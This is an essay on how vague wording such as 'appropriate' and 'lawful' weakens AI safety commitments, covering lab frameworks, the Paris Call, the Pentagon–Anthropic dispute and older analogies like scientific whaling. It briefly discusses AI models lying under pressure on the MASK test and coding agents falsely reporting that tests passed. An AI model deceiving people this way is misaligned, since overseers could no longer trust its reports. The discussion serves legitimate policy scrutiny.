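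Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework, which OpenAI credits as one influence on its own criteria, reserves its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If "uniquely" means that nothing else in the world could do the same, two companies with equally dangerous models could each point to the other's, and neither model would qualify. Both would qualify if the comparison is only with tools that existed before modern AI. The word alone does not settle which comparison to make, and the choice matters more as more developers reach the same level.

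OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement use 2024 as the baseline. A model can reach Critical by producing a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, "sustainably for several months". A company could watch its research speed up fivefold and correctly say, for the first few months, that its model had not met this test. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and also offers an earlier one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but doesn't define that phrase with a number or a test.

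### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Even after a model crosses a threshold, the framework lets OpenAI reduce the required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must then judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

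The case for such a clause resembles the one for releasing open models that are less capable than existing ones: if criminals can get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards mostly inconvenience honest users. A company that keeps its safeguards also loses customers to a less careful competitor, which doesn't improve safety.

The conditions are better than nothing, and the duty to announce the change is probably the most useful because it lets critics object. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak. If the rival's safeguards stop 5% of harmful requests and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could drop to 10% and still meet it. Only the condition on overall risk could prevent this, and it gets easier to meet as the world gets more dangerous, because each company's contribution looks smaller compared with everyone else's. If every developer had this clause, the least careful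 one could end up setting the level of safeguards for all of them.

OpenAI's framework also mentions rivals in a less conspicuous passage, on ordinary releases. When the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether a release has sufficient safeguards, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. This passage does not repeat the duty to make a public announcement.

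### Limits set in numbers

Developers could avoid arguments over "many" and "hardened" by setting numerical limits. OpenAI partly does this when it tests models. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it set a passing score for each of three cybersecurity tests and treated passing all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. Earlier models had failed at least one. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, was not consistent enough.

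OpenAI associated consistency with CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, or 102 attempts, so the models differed by about three attempts, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.3-Codex did much better in simulated networks, where it passed 80% of the scenarios compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, so there were good reasons to treat it with more caution. But only GPT-5.3-Codex got the High rating, even though the two models were nearly indistinguishable on consistency.

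xAI went further and made a number part of its framework. MASK is a test of whether a model, when it is under pressure to lie, contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. According to Gallagher, the version of the framework that xAI published in August 2025 did not allow the company to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on this test. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%.

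xAI claimed that the limit did not apply to this coding model. People do rarely ask a coding model the kinds of questions that MASK uses to put models under pressure, but honesty matters in coding too, because a programmer who leaves a model to work alone needs to know whether it really ran the tests it reports as passed. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater when models act on their own, as coding models often do. If xAI believed that coding models needed a different limit, it could have written one into the framework it had finished a week before.

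xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but she also describes it as just below the threshold, so she presumably means the rate of lying. The model complied, by a single percentage point.

We can learn very little about the model from a margin that small. On a test with 1,000 independent questions, a result of 49% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the same model could easily have gone over the limit on another set of questions. A model that really lies 51% of the time has roughly a one in four chance of scoring below 50% on such a test. If its developer tests it on three fresh sets of questions and reports only the best result, the chance rises to nearly 60%. There is no sign that xAI did this. A developer could rule it out by fixing the number of attempts in advance and requiring the score to be below the limit by more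 than the margin of error. Grok 4.1 Thinking's score would not have met that requirement on a test of 1,000 questions.

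## Qualifying words in company and government promises

A developer whose model is in scope and over every threshold may still have to do very little if the duty is qualified by words such as "appropriate". Drafters often have good reasons to use these words, since nobody can foresee every case. But when the text doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, the party that made the promise usually does.

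### Outside testing in the Paris Call

The Paris Call of November 2026 shows how much a few qualifying words can weaken a promise, because it contains a heavily qualified promise next to a nearly unqualified one. In the text that the Dutch government published, developers of frontier models commit to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators". This commitment applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

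"Where appropriate" makes the whole duty conditional. A developer might consider outside testing inappropriate because the model contains trade secrets, because a launch is a week away, or because its own staff have already run similar tests.

"Proportionate to the risk" is a better qualifier, since it ties the amount of testing to risk rather than to the developer's convenience. A translation model doesn't need as much testing as a model capable of hacking, and a developer that has called its model very dangerous cannot easily defend a token test. But the developer estimates the risk, and outside evaluation exists partly to check that estimate. A developer that sincerely underestimates the risk will also underestimate how much outside testing its commitment requires.

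"Where appropriate" governs whether the testing happens, and the repeated "as appropriate" probably governs how. On that reading, a developer could agree that its model needs outside testing but give the evaluators only three days with the version that customers use. They would learn little about what the model can do once someone has got past its refusals.

The phrase about existing practices may be meant to protect agreements that some developers already have with government testing institutes. But it also defines the new duty by what developers already do, whereas people usually promise something they would not otherwise do. A developer that gives outsiders a week of access can meet the commitment without giving them more time, and one that has never given outsiders access could argue that it has no practice to be consistent with.

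The clause has no timetable, so the evaluation could take place after the release. It also leaves open whether an evaluator chosen and paid by the developer counts as "independent".

Some conduct would still breach the clause. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, announces that its new model can find unknown flaws in well-protected software. It has a standing agreement under which a national institute examines such models. The institute asks for access, but Larkfield refuses without giving a reason and lets no other evaluator in. No good-faith reading could excuse this, because Larkfield has acknowledged the risk and already has an arrangement with a qualified evaluator. With slightly different details, however, Larkfield would have a defence. It could cite security concerns and claim to have judged what was appropriate, or offer access six weeks after release and claim to have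 supported an evaluation.

The same sentence of the Call also commits developers to disclose their models' "capabilities, limitations, and known risks". The words "where appropriate" come only after this commitment, so hiding a known and serious risk would be a fairly clear breach. But the text does not specify who should receive the information, and a developer that avoids looking for a risk will not know of it and so need not disclose it.

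Elsewhere in the Call, all signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards and to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", without the qualifier "where appropriate". This is much stronger, but "competent national authorities" must have established or recognised the standards. Where none has, signatories have no standards to comply with. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, did not sign.

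### The shutdown clause beside it

Immediately after the testing promise, developers commit to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The promise explicitly includes training and internal use, which many earlier commitments left out or covered only vaguely.

The one important qualifier is "within their control", which is fair because a developer cannot switch off a copy of its model that a stranger has downloaded. The qualifier gives less protection for open-weight models, but it reflects a limit on what the developer can do and gives it no discretion over how much to do.

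A breach is therefore easier to describe. If Larkfield starts a large training run and has no means of stopping it, Larkfield has broken its promise, regardless of what it considers appropriate. An inspector could check whether Larkfield can stop a run by asking for a demonstration. The drafters presumably had in mind something like the central halt system that OpenAI built after its incidents in 2026.

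The clause is still weaker than it may sound. Developers promise to have a shutdown mechanism, but they do not commit to using it in any particular circumstances. The text sets no maximum time for a shutdown, and it gives "restrictions" and "pauses" as examples of what the mechanism may do, so a developer could perhaps comply with a system that only limits a model's access to tools.

The verbs become weaker further down the developers' list. Developers "acknowledge" the risk from people removing a model's safeguards, and "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management and real-time monitoring. On incident reports, the signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A company can acknowledge and recognise these things without changing what it does.

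### Critics, supporters and the price of signatures

President Macron's summary omitted all of the text's qualifiers. In a post that Stanciuc reproduces, he announced that everyone had made commitments, including to better independent and public evaluation of the risks of the most advanced models. "Everyone" was also an overstatement, because the US government did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had joined the discussions.

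The French safety group CeSIA objected that the Call could not be enforced. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* argues more generally for common red lines and an international body to verify them, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Without these, CeSIA expects companies to abandon, get around or ignore voluntary principles sooner or later.

Other safety organisations thought the text worth supporting. The Prime Minister of Canada lists LawZero, founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and the French group SaferAI among the civil society signatories. The case for signing is that a weak common text gives governments something to strengthen later, and that companies will more readily accept a first step that does not bind them to details nobody has worked out. Evaluation methods are changing quickly, and a clause that fixed the number of days or the type of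 access in 2026 might be out of date by 2028.

It is hard to tell how many signatories soft wording attracts. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a short, broad declaration from an earlier Paris meeting, in February 2025, which had more signatories than the declarations from Bletchley (29) or Seoul (11). China signed it, but the United Kingdom refused, partly because it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance", while the United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. Vague wording can therefore deter signatories as well as attract them. The UK did sign the Paris Call of 2026, which is more specific about security.

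The nine companies on the Dutch government's list of 10 November, the latest official one, accepted a nearly unqualified promise about a shutdown mechanism and a heavily qualified one about outside testing in the same paragraph. They were evidently willing to sign firm wording on some subjects. Only the testing promise may have needed so many qualifiers because outside testing gives outsiders access to a valuable model and perhaps a reason to criticise it, whereas a shutdown mechanism stays inside the company.

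Governments also paid attention to single words. The Canadian copy of the Call lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need urgent results. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which went online about an hour later, adds "verification", as does the Dutch copy. The word creates no duty, because it appears only in a description of what the participants agreed was important, but anyone who later proposes inspections can quote it.

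US officials preferred a separate text. At the end of September 2026, AI companies had signed an accord at the White House. Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) described it as a "moral" agreement by the companies to police themselves.

### Seoul's exceptions to disclosure

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to be open with the public about how they carry them out, except where this would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

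Both exceptions have an obvious purpose. One lets a company withhold instructions for getting a model to design a pathogen, and the other lets it keep competitors from learning how the model was built. But a company may withhold information only "insofar as" an exception applies, so one dangerous page does not justify withholding the rest of a safety report.

However, it is unclear whether the test of proportion covers both exceptions or only the commercial one. If it covers only the commercial one, a company could withhold information over any increase in risk, however small. A bad test result is also commercially sensitive, because customers may leave when they learn of it, so the commercial exception could cover what the public most needs to know. A fair weighing would favour publication, but the company does the weighing, and outsiders can hardly challenge its decision without seeing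 what it withheld.

The signatories should still share the fuller information with trusted parties such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate". A company would breach the promise if it published nothing about its framework and could not cite a danger or trade secret as the reason, but a thin summary would probably be enough to comply.

### OpenAI's 20% of compute

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, and it is one of the scarcest resources in an AI company.

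The promise covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, though many people remembered it as 20% of all OpenAI's compute. This fixed the amount while OpenAI was growing very quickly. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute per year when it makes its promise, and its supply doubles every year after the first. Over four years, it has 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units.

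| Reading of the promise | Units over four years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute each year | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the original annual supply, every year | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20% of one year's original supply, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% |

The most demanding interpretation requires fifteen times as much as the least demanding. The phrase "secured to date" rules out the most demanding one but fits both of the others.

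OpenAI seems not to have kept its promise to the team, even on a modest reading. In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported that the team had never come close to receiving the promised 20%. Fortune's sources, about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power and had never made clear how it would calculate the 20%. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute".

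That summer, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that OpenAI had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that it had always intended the commitment for safety work across the company, not for one team.

This answer has some merit, because the 2023 announcement did expect many teams to contribute. But the announcement concerned one problem, the alignment of superintelligent systems, and "safety" is much broader. It could include filtering harmful requests to a chatbot, which OpenAI had to do anyway to sell its product. Kwon's version also dropped "secured to date", so the promised amount may have grown even as the purpose became easier to satisfy. OpenAI did not publish figures that would let outsiders check either version of the pledge.

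### The testing agreement announced at Bletchley

Outsiders could at least compare the later answer with the text of OpenAI's pledge. The British government gave them less to check in November 2023, at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before their release. The companies he named included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

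The official press release was worded more cautiously. It stated only that governments and companies acknowledged they each had an essential part in testing new models before and after deployment, and that this would include working together on tests for dangerous capabilities. The government never published terms specifying which models the agreement covered, how long before release testers would get them, what kind of access testers would have, or what would happen if they found something dangerous.

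Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not been giving Britain's new AI Safety Institute access to their models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The companies had broken a promise if they had agreed to let the institute test every new model, but not if they had only recognised that testing was important and agreed to collaborate in some way.

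Companies that commented at the time did not deny having agreed to something, so there was probably at least an informal understanding. They may have gone against its intent, but nobody could point to a sentence they had violated. Cooperation improved later in 2024, when the British and American institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But the missing terms still mattered. Google, for example, would not say when British testers had received Gemini 2.5 Pro.

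An unpublished agreement can suit both sides, because the government gets an announcement and the companies get credit without a text that critics can hold them to. A more innocent explanation is that the institute was new and neither side yet knew what testing would require. Even then, the government could have published a provisional text and promised to revise it.

### National-security exclusions

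Governments also limit the rules that apply to them. The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption applies whether a public agency or a private contractor does the work.

Whether the Act applies depends on the word "exclusively". The Act doesn't cover an army's use of a commercial image-recognition system adapted and used only to find tanks, but it does apply to a police force that uses the same system to find suspects in a crowd. A recital confirms that a system built for the military comes under the Act when someone uses it for civilian purposes or law enforcement, even temporarily.

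The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a broader exclusion. States need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and it does not cover matters of national defence. "Related to" covers far more than the EU's "exclusively for". A government could argue that a police system for watching a protest is related to national security because extremists might attend, even if the police also use the system for ordinary crime. The EU's wording would keep that system in scope because of its mixed use.

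Under the convention, a state that uses the national-security exclusion is still expected to act consistently with international law, including its human rights obligations, and to respect democratic institutions. Those obligations would bind the state anyway, so the condition mostly restates existing limits. The state avoids the convention's specific requirements for AI, such as documentation that would let an affected person contest a decision.

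In practice, the Convention's national security exclusion comes close to a *self-judging clause*, in which the party bound by the clause decides when it applies. Each state decides in the first instance what its national security interests are, and much of the evidence is secret. Some exclusion was probably unavoidable, since governments rarely let an international body examine their intelligence work, and EU treaties leave national security to the member states. But the drafters could have limited the exclusion to activities "exclusively for" national security, and they chose "related to", which excludes more.

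### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy on autonomous weapons depends on a similar phrase. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

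The directive does not require a human to approve each attack, though people often read it that way. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on such weapons, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no fixed level of judgement suits every situation. For example, when a ship's gun defends against incoming missiles, they may arrive within seconds of each other, and a sailor who had to approve each shot would be too slow. Humans instead use their judgement to decide when to switch the system on and what it may shoot at.

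The same flexibility could allow a drone to search a whole city for days and choose which people to attack, if officials considered a commander's choice of the city to be enough. A weapon designed to give commanders no control over the place, the time or the type of target would surely breach the directive, but the word offers very little guidance on cases between these two.

The directive is still firmer than the Paris Call's testing clause because it names who decides. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. These officials all work for the department, which can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

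### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The directive became important to AI companies in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use the Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic already supplied Claude to the military, including on classified networks. It accepted nearly all military uses but insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

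Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from commercial brokers without a warrant. A person can examine only a few of these records, but a model could combine them into a profile of nearly everybody. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but thought current models were too unreliable for them.

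Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they described as illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. They objected to a private supplier having a veto over lawful military operations. Their objection was reasonable, because elected governments, unlike Anthropic, answer to voters for how they use force, and a commander cannot stop during an operation to ask a company how it interprets "fully".

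The Pentagon apparently came close to writing the two exceptions into the contract. Anthropic said the department had offered compromise wording, but with legal language that would let it disregard the safeguards at will. The Atlantic reported that the Pentagon had been willing to promise not to use Claude for either purpose, but had qualified the promises with phrases such as "as appropriate".

The talks failed on 27 February. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. CeSIA's *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand* reports that the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose considered this by far the worst punitive action the US government had taken against a large American company in a long time.

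That evening, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement upheld much the same limits. OpenAI published parts of the contract the next day. On 2 March, after heavy criticism, it announced additional wording on surveillance.

| Subject | Anthropic's exceptions | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, apart from the two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
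| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance of Americans | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information; from March, no intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |

Anthropic's exception for weapons would have applied whatever the law permitted, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. US law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires appropriate human judgement but not human control of each attack. So if the department reviewed and approved a fully autonomous weapon, OpenAI's clause might not prohibit anything.

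The word "lawful" also lets the Pentagon's lawyers be the first to interpret what it allows, and the law can change. OpenAI answered that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this for the directive, which it cites by date, but is less clear about the general permission, because "all lawful purposes" has no date.

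The March wording on surveillance is considerably better. It explicitly covers tracking Americans through commercially acquired personal data, which was Amodei's main example of a harmful but lawful practice. It also goes further than Anthropic's exception in one respect, because it is not limited to "mass" surveillance.

But the clause prohibits only "intentionally" using the AI for this purpose, so it does not cover incidental surveillance. Suppose an analyst has a model read the messages of 10,000 foreigners abroad, including conversations with 3,000 Americans. The model has read what the Americans wrote, but the analyst did not intend to monitor them. Some exception of this kind is necessary, because almost any foreign intelligence work picks up a few Americans' messages. The case is harder when somebody later searches the collected messages for one American by name. In ordinary language,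 that search is deliberate. However, the clause begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", and the government has long maintained that the law allows many such searches, so the Pentagon could argue that the clause allows them too.

Neither company's terms protect foreigners abroad, and the term "US persons", as surveillance law defines it, does not include people in the country on a student or tourist visa. Anthropic's exceptions also contain qualifiers. Excluding "mass" surveillance still allows surveillance of a smaller group, and excluding "fully" autonomous weapons still allows a weapon that chooses its targets while a tired operator approves each one in two seconds.

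OpenAI's strongest defence rests on how it would supply its models rather than on the wording of its contract. It said that it would provide them only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems and involve its own security-cleared staff. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. Cloud-only access would therefore prevent some uses, but a model in a data centre could still pick targets for a weapon that runs simpler software. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon had agreed not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, use the service without a further contract change. In principle, an outsider could check that limit much more easily than anyone's intentions.

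According to CeSIA, critics thought Altman had left the clauses ambiguous enough to satisfy the Pentagon while appearing to keep his commitments. About a hundred OpenAI employees had called on him to resist the Pentagon's pressure, and the affair contributed to a boycott of ChatGPT. Altman conceded that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, but said that he had wanted to calm the dispute and that the Pentagon should offer every company the same terms.

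Amodei suggested a different reason for the Pentagon's choice. According to CeSIA, he pointed out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had recently given $25 million to a pro-Trump campaign. The contract wording fits both explanations. OpenAI accepted a much weaker limit on weapons, which gave the Pentagon a practical reason to prefer its contract. But the Pentagon also agreed within days to surveillance language fairly close to what Anthropic had wanted, which suggests that the wording was not the only obstacle.

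Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the president's order and the supply-chain designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend another designation made under a different law. Together, the rulings kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts while its case continued, but allowed other agencies to use its models. Both rulings concerned the government's treatment of Anthropic, so neither court had to decide what "lawful" or "intentionally" would permit under OpenAI's contract.

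## What whaling, food advertising and car standards show

AI commitments are too recent for anyone to know how well their definitions will work. Four older promises, about whaling, advertising to children, cars and chemical plants, date back decades. In each case, the party bound by the rule benefited from a convenient definition, others tried to fix it, and enough time has passed to judge whether the fix worked.

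### Whaling "for purposes of scientific research"

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which runs the 1946 whaling convention, voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the middle of the decade. The ban does not apply to whales killed under Article VIII of the convention, which lets member governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government decides how many whales a permit covers, and the convention allows the sale of the meat.

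The ban took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season, and Japan started a research programme in the Antarctic the next season. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*, Japan's Antarctic fleet killed 1,941 minke whales in the last commercial season and 273 in the first research season. The research catch rose to about 440 a year by the mid-1990s, and in 2005 a second programme, JARPA II, roughly doubled the target. According to Mongabay's *Japan resumes commercial whale hunting* (2019), all countries together had taken nearly 18,000 whales under research permits since 1986, and Japan took the vast majority of them.

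Australia sued Japan in 2010, arguing that the JARPA II research programme was a guise for commercial whaling. Japan answered that supporters of the whaling ban had justified it by the lack of good data on whale stocks, so it made sense to collect some. In its March 2014 judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic*, the International Court of Justice accepted that killing whales can have a place in science and that JARPA II broadly counted as scientific research. But the court also compared the research plan with what the fleet had done.

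| Species | Yearly target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke whale | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whale | 50, after a two-year trial | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback whale | 50, after a two-year trial | None |

One of the programme's main aims was to model how the three species compete for food, and Japan used this to justify the high target for minke whales. Japan never revised the plan, even though the fleet's main ship could not haul larger whales aboard and Japan had suspended the humpback hunt for diplomatic reasons. When Australia pointed to the shortfall in minke whales, Japan replied that smaller samples could still give useful results over a longer period. That made it harder to explain why the plan had called for 850 a year. Japan also blamed sabotage by activists, which the judges thought plausible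 for some seasons, but the catch had already fallen to 505 in one season and 551 in another before the incidents Japan cited.

After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme. They used data from nine whales and did not address the programme's aims. Japan objected that nobody could fairly assess the results before a review due in 2014. The head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had also weakened its case by telling parliament in 2012 that the programme was needed "to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat".

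The court first considers whether a programme involves scientific research at all. It then decides whether the killing is "for purposes of" that research by examining whether the programme's design and implementation are reasonable in relation to its stated aims. Relevant evidence includes the scale of the killing, how the researchers chose their sample sizes, the gap between target and catch, the time frame, the scientific output and cooperation with other researchers. A programme can therefore be real research and still not qualify for the research exception. The judges did not have to define science, rank research projects or prove that Japan was insincere. They held that the purpose of the killing "cannot depend simply on that State's perception", and found by twelve votes to four that JARPA II failed the second step.

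The majority also refused to exempt a third kind of whaling, neither scientific nor commercial. It held that the ban covered all whaling outside the research exception, apart from subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples. Abdulqawi Yusuf, one of the four dissenting judges, objected in the *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* that the ban covers only commercial whaling and that the court had never shown JARPA II to be commercial. The literal wording gave his objection some support. But under his reading, a government could have avoided the ban with a programme that did not qualify as scientific, as long as nobody could prove it was commercial.

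Japan obeyed the order to revoke its permits and killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. It then designed a new programme. The Institute of Cetacean Research, which carried out the hunts, said the programme followed guidelines taken from the judgment. The Tokyo Foundation records that the target fell from 1,035 whales a year to 333, all of them minke. In October 2015, shortly before the new hunt began, Japan excluded disputes about the living resources of the sea from the cases that other countries could bring against it at the court.

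The commission also tried to repair the review process with a 2016 resolution, reproduced by InforMEA, that added the court's factors to the scientific review of new permits. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade reports that a majority of the members at a commission meeting judged that the new programme was still not "for purposes of scientific research" and asked Japan to stop the killing. Japan did not have to comply, because each government still issued its own permits.

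Japan left the convention in 2019. According to Yiallourides in *Understanding Japan's Resumption of Commercial Whaling under International Law*, it then began openly commercial whaling in its own Pacific waters, with a first-year quota of 383 whales, and gave up the Antarctic hunt. The repair eventually worked for Antarctic whales, but it did not stop Japan from whaling. The commission can no longer set limits for Japan, though Yiallourides argues that the law of the sea still requires it to cooperate with other countries on conservation. The ban still applies to the remaining members. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that a proposal to open a path back to commercial hunting failed that October.

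### Advertising "directed to children"

In 2006, after warnings that food advertising contributed to childhood obesity, large US food companies set up the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative. Members promised that advertising directed to children would show only healthier products, and some promised not to advertise to children at all. Most members counted a television programme as child-directed if children under 12 made up at least 35% of its audience.

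That is a high bar, because children are only about an eighth of the US population. If *s* is the threshold as a fraction of the audience, a programme reaches it only when a child is

*r* = 7*s* / (1 − *s*)

times as likely to be watching as anyone else.

| Threshold | Required value of *r* |
|---|---|
| 35% | 3.8 |
| 30% | 3.0 |
| 25% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 1.8 |

A family talent show with ten million viewers, of whom two million are children, falls below every threshold in the table except the last. A cartoon with 300,000 viewers, of whom 150,000 are children, is above all of them. A company could keep its promise while advertising sweets during the talent show, which reaches more than thirteen times as many children as the cartoon.

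In *Redefining "Child-Directed Advertising" to Reduce Unhealthy Television Food Advertising*, Harris, Sarda and colleagues (2013) used 2009 audience data to show that only 45% to 48% of the food advertisements children saw ran during programmes that met the 35% definition. Counting programmes with audiences that were at least 20% children, or with at least 100,000 child viewers, would have covered about 70%.

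A separate pledge for confectionery companies, launched in 2016, had a different weakness. The UConn Rudd Center's *FACTS 2017 Conclusions* (2017) found that the companies kept the pledge, but that it had little effect on how many advertisements for sweets children saw, because these companies had advertised little beforehand.

In Healthy Eating Research's *Recommendations for Responsible Food Marketing to Children* (2015), public health experts proposed a threshold of 25% and recommended also counting any marketing whose techniques or setting suggested that it was aimed at children. The second change matters more, because a cartoon mascot can show that an advertiser is targeting children even when most of the audience is adult. The industry has partly followed these recommendations. According to BBB National Programs' *CFBAI Core Principles & Uniform Nutrition Criteria*, the current threshold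 is 30%, though some companies use 25%, and the age limit is now under 13.

The pledge's organisers report that children saw 96% fewer food advertisements on children's television in 2022 than in 2013, and that about 80% of participating companies do not advertise food in children's media at all (FoodNavigator, *Food companies further limit advertising to children across digital media*, 2026). The 96% figure covers only the kind of programme the pledge was about, so it leaves out the talent show. Part of the drop also comes from children watching less television. The UConn Rudd Center had already found that falling viewing time contributed to the decline in food advertisements children saw on other programmes.

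Many of those children went to YouTube, where the dispute has moved from what counts as "child-directed" to what counts as an "advertisement". FoodNavigator cites research from the *Journal of the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics* in which three-quarters of children saw branded food content on YouTube. BBB National Programs' *CFBAI Overview Graphic* cites what appears to be the same research as evidence that the pledge works, because the children saw no food advertisements on YouTube Kids and very few on the main site. These findings can both be true, because a video in which a popular presenter eats a branded snack shows children the brand whether or not anyone classifies the video as an advertisement.

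The companies seem to have kept the pledge well, and it probably removed most food advertising from children's television. It did much less about the food advertising children saw elsewhere, where they increasingly spent their time.

### Cars that counted as trucks

The United States introduced fuel economy standards in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo. Each manufacturer's cars had to reach a certain average, and a lower standard applied to "light trucks", mainly pickups and vans. The original reason for the lower standard was fair, because farmers and builders needed vehicles that could carry heavy loads, and these used more fuel.

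By the mid-2000s the standards were 27.5 miles per gallon for cars and 21 for trucks, according to the Sun Journal. Vehicles such as the Subaru Outback, the Ford Freestyle and the Chrysler PT Cruiser qualified as trucks although their makers had based them on cars. The regulations defined a truck by physical features that a designer could add to a car. Work Truck's *Bush Administration Could Redefine 'Car' and 'Light Truck'* (2003) mentions the PT Cruiser's seats, which folded flat to create a cargo floor. Subaru raised the Outback's ground clearance. The rules also exempted vehicles with a gross weight above 8,500 pounds, such as the Hummer H1, from both standards.

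Reclassifying a car as a truck could raise a manufacturer's average fuel economy in both categories. Suppose a company sells 90 small cars at 28 miles per gallon, 10 wagons at 23 and 100 pickups at 20.9. If it changes the seats so that the wagons count as trucks, the car average rises because the wagons were pulling it down, and the truck average rises because the wagons are more efficient than the pickups.

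| Average, in miles per gallon | Wagons count as cars | Wagons count as trucks | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 27.4 | 28.0 | 27.5 |
| Trucks | 20.9 | 21.1 | 21 |

The company fails both standards when its wagons count as cars and meets both when they count as trucks, although its vehicles burn the same amount of fuel either way. The wagons use more fuel than the company's average car but less than its average truck, so moving them to the truck category improves both averages.

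Light trucks made up about a fifth of new passenger vehicles in the mid-1970s and about half by the early 2000s. If every manufacturer had exactly met the car and light-truck standards throughout, this shift alone would have lowered the overall average from 25.9 to 23.8 miles per gallon. According to a press report excerpted in *A Truck-sized Loophole* (Chavan, 2004), new vehicles were less fuel-efficient on average than two decades earlier, despite better technology.

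The rule was not the only cause. The Miami Herald points out that sport utility vehicles (SUVs) were also more profitable than ordinary cars, and many customers liked them. Manufacturers would probably have sold many SUVs under a single standard too, but the weaker truck standard made it cheaper to do so.

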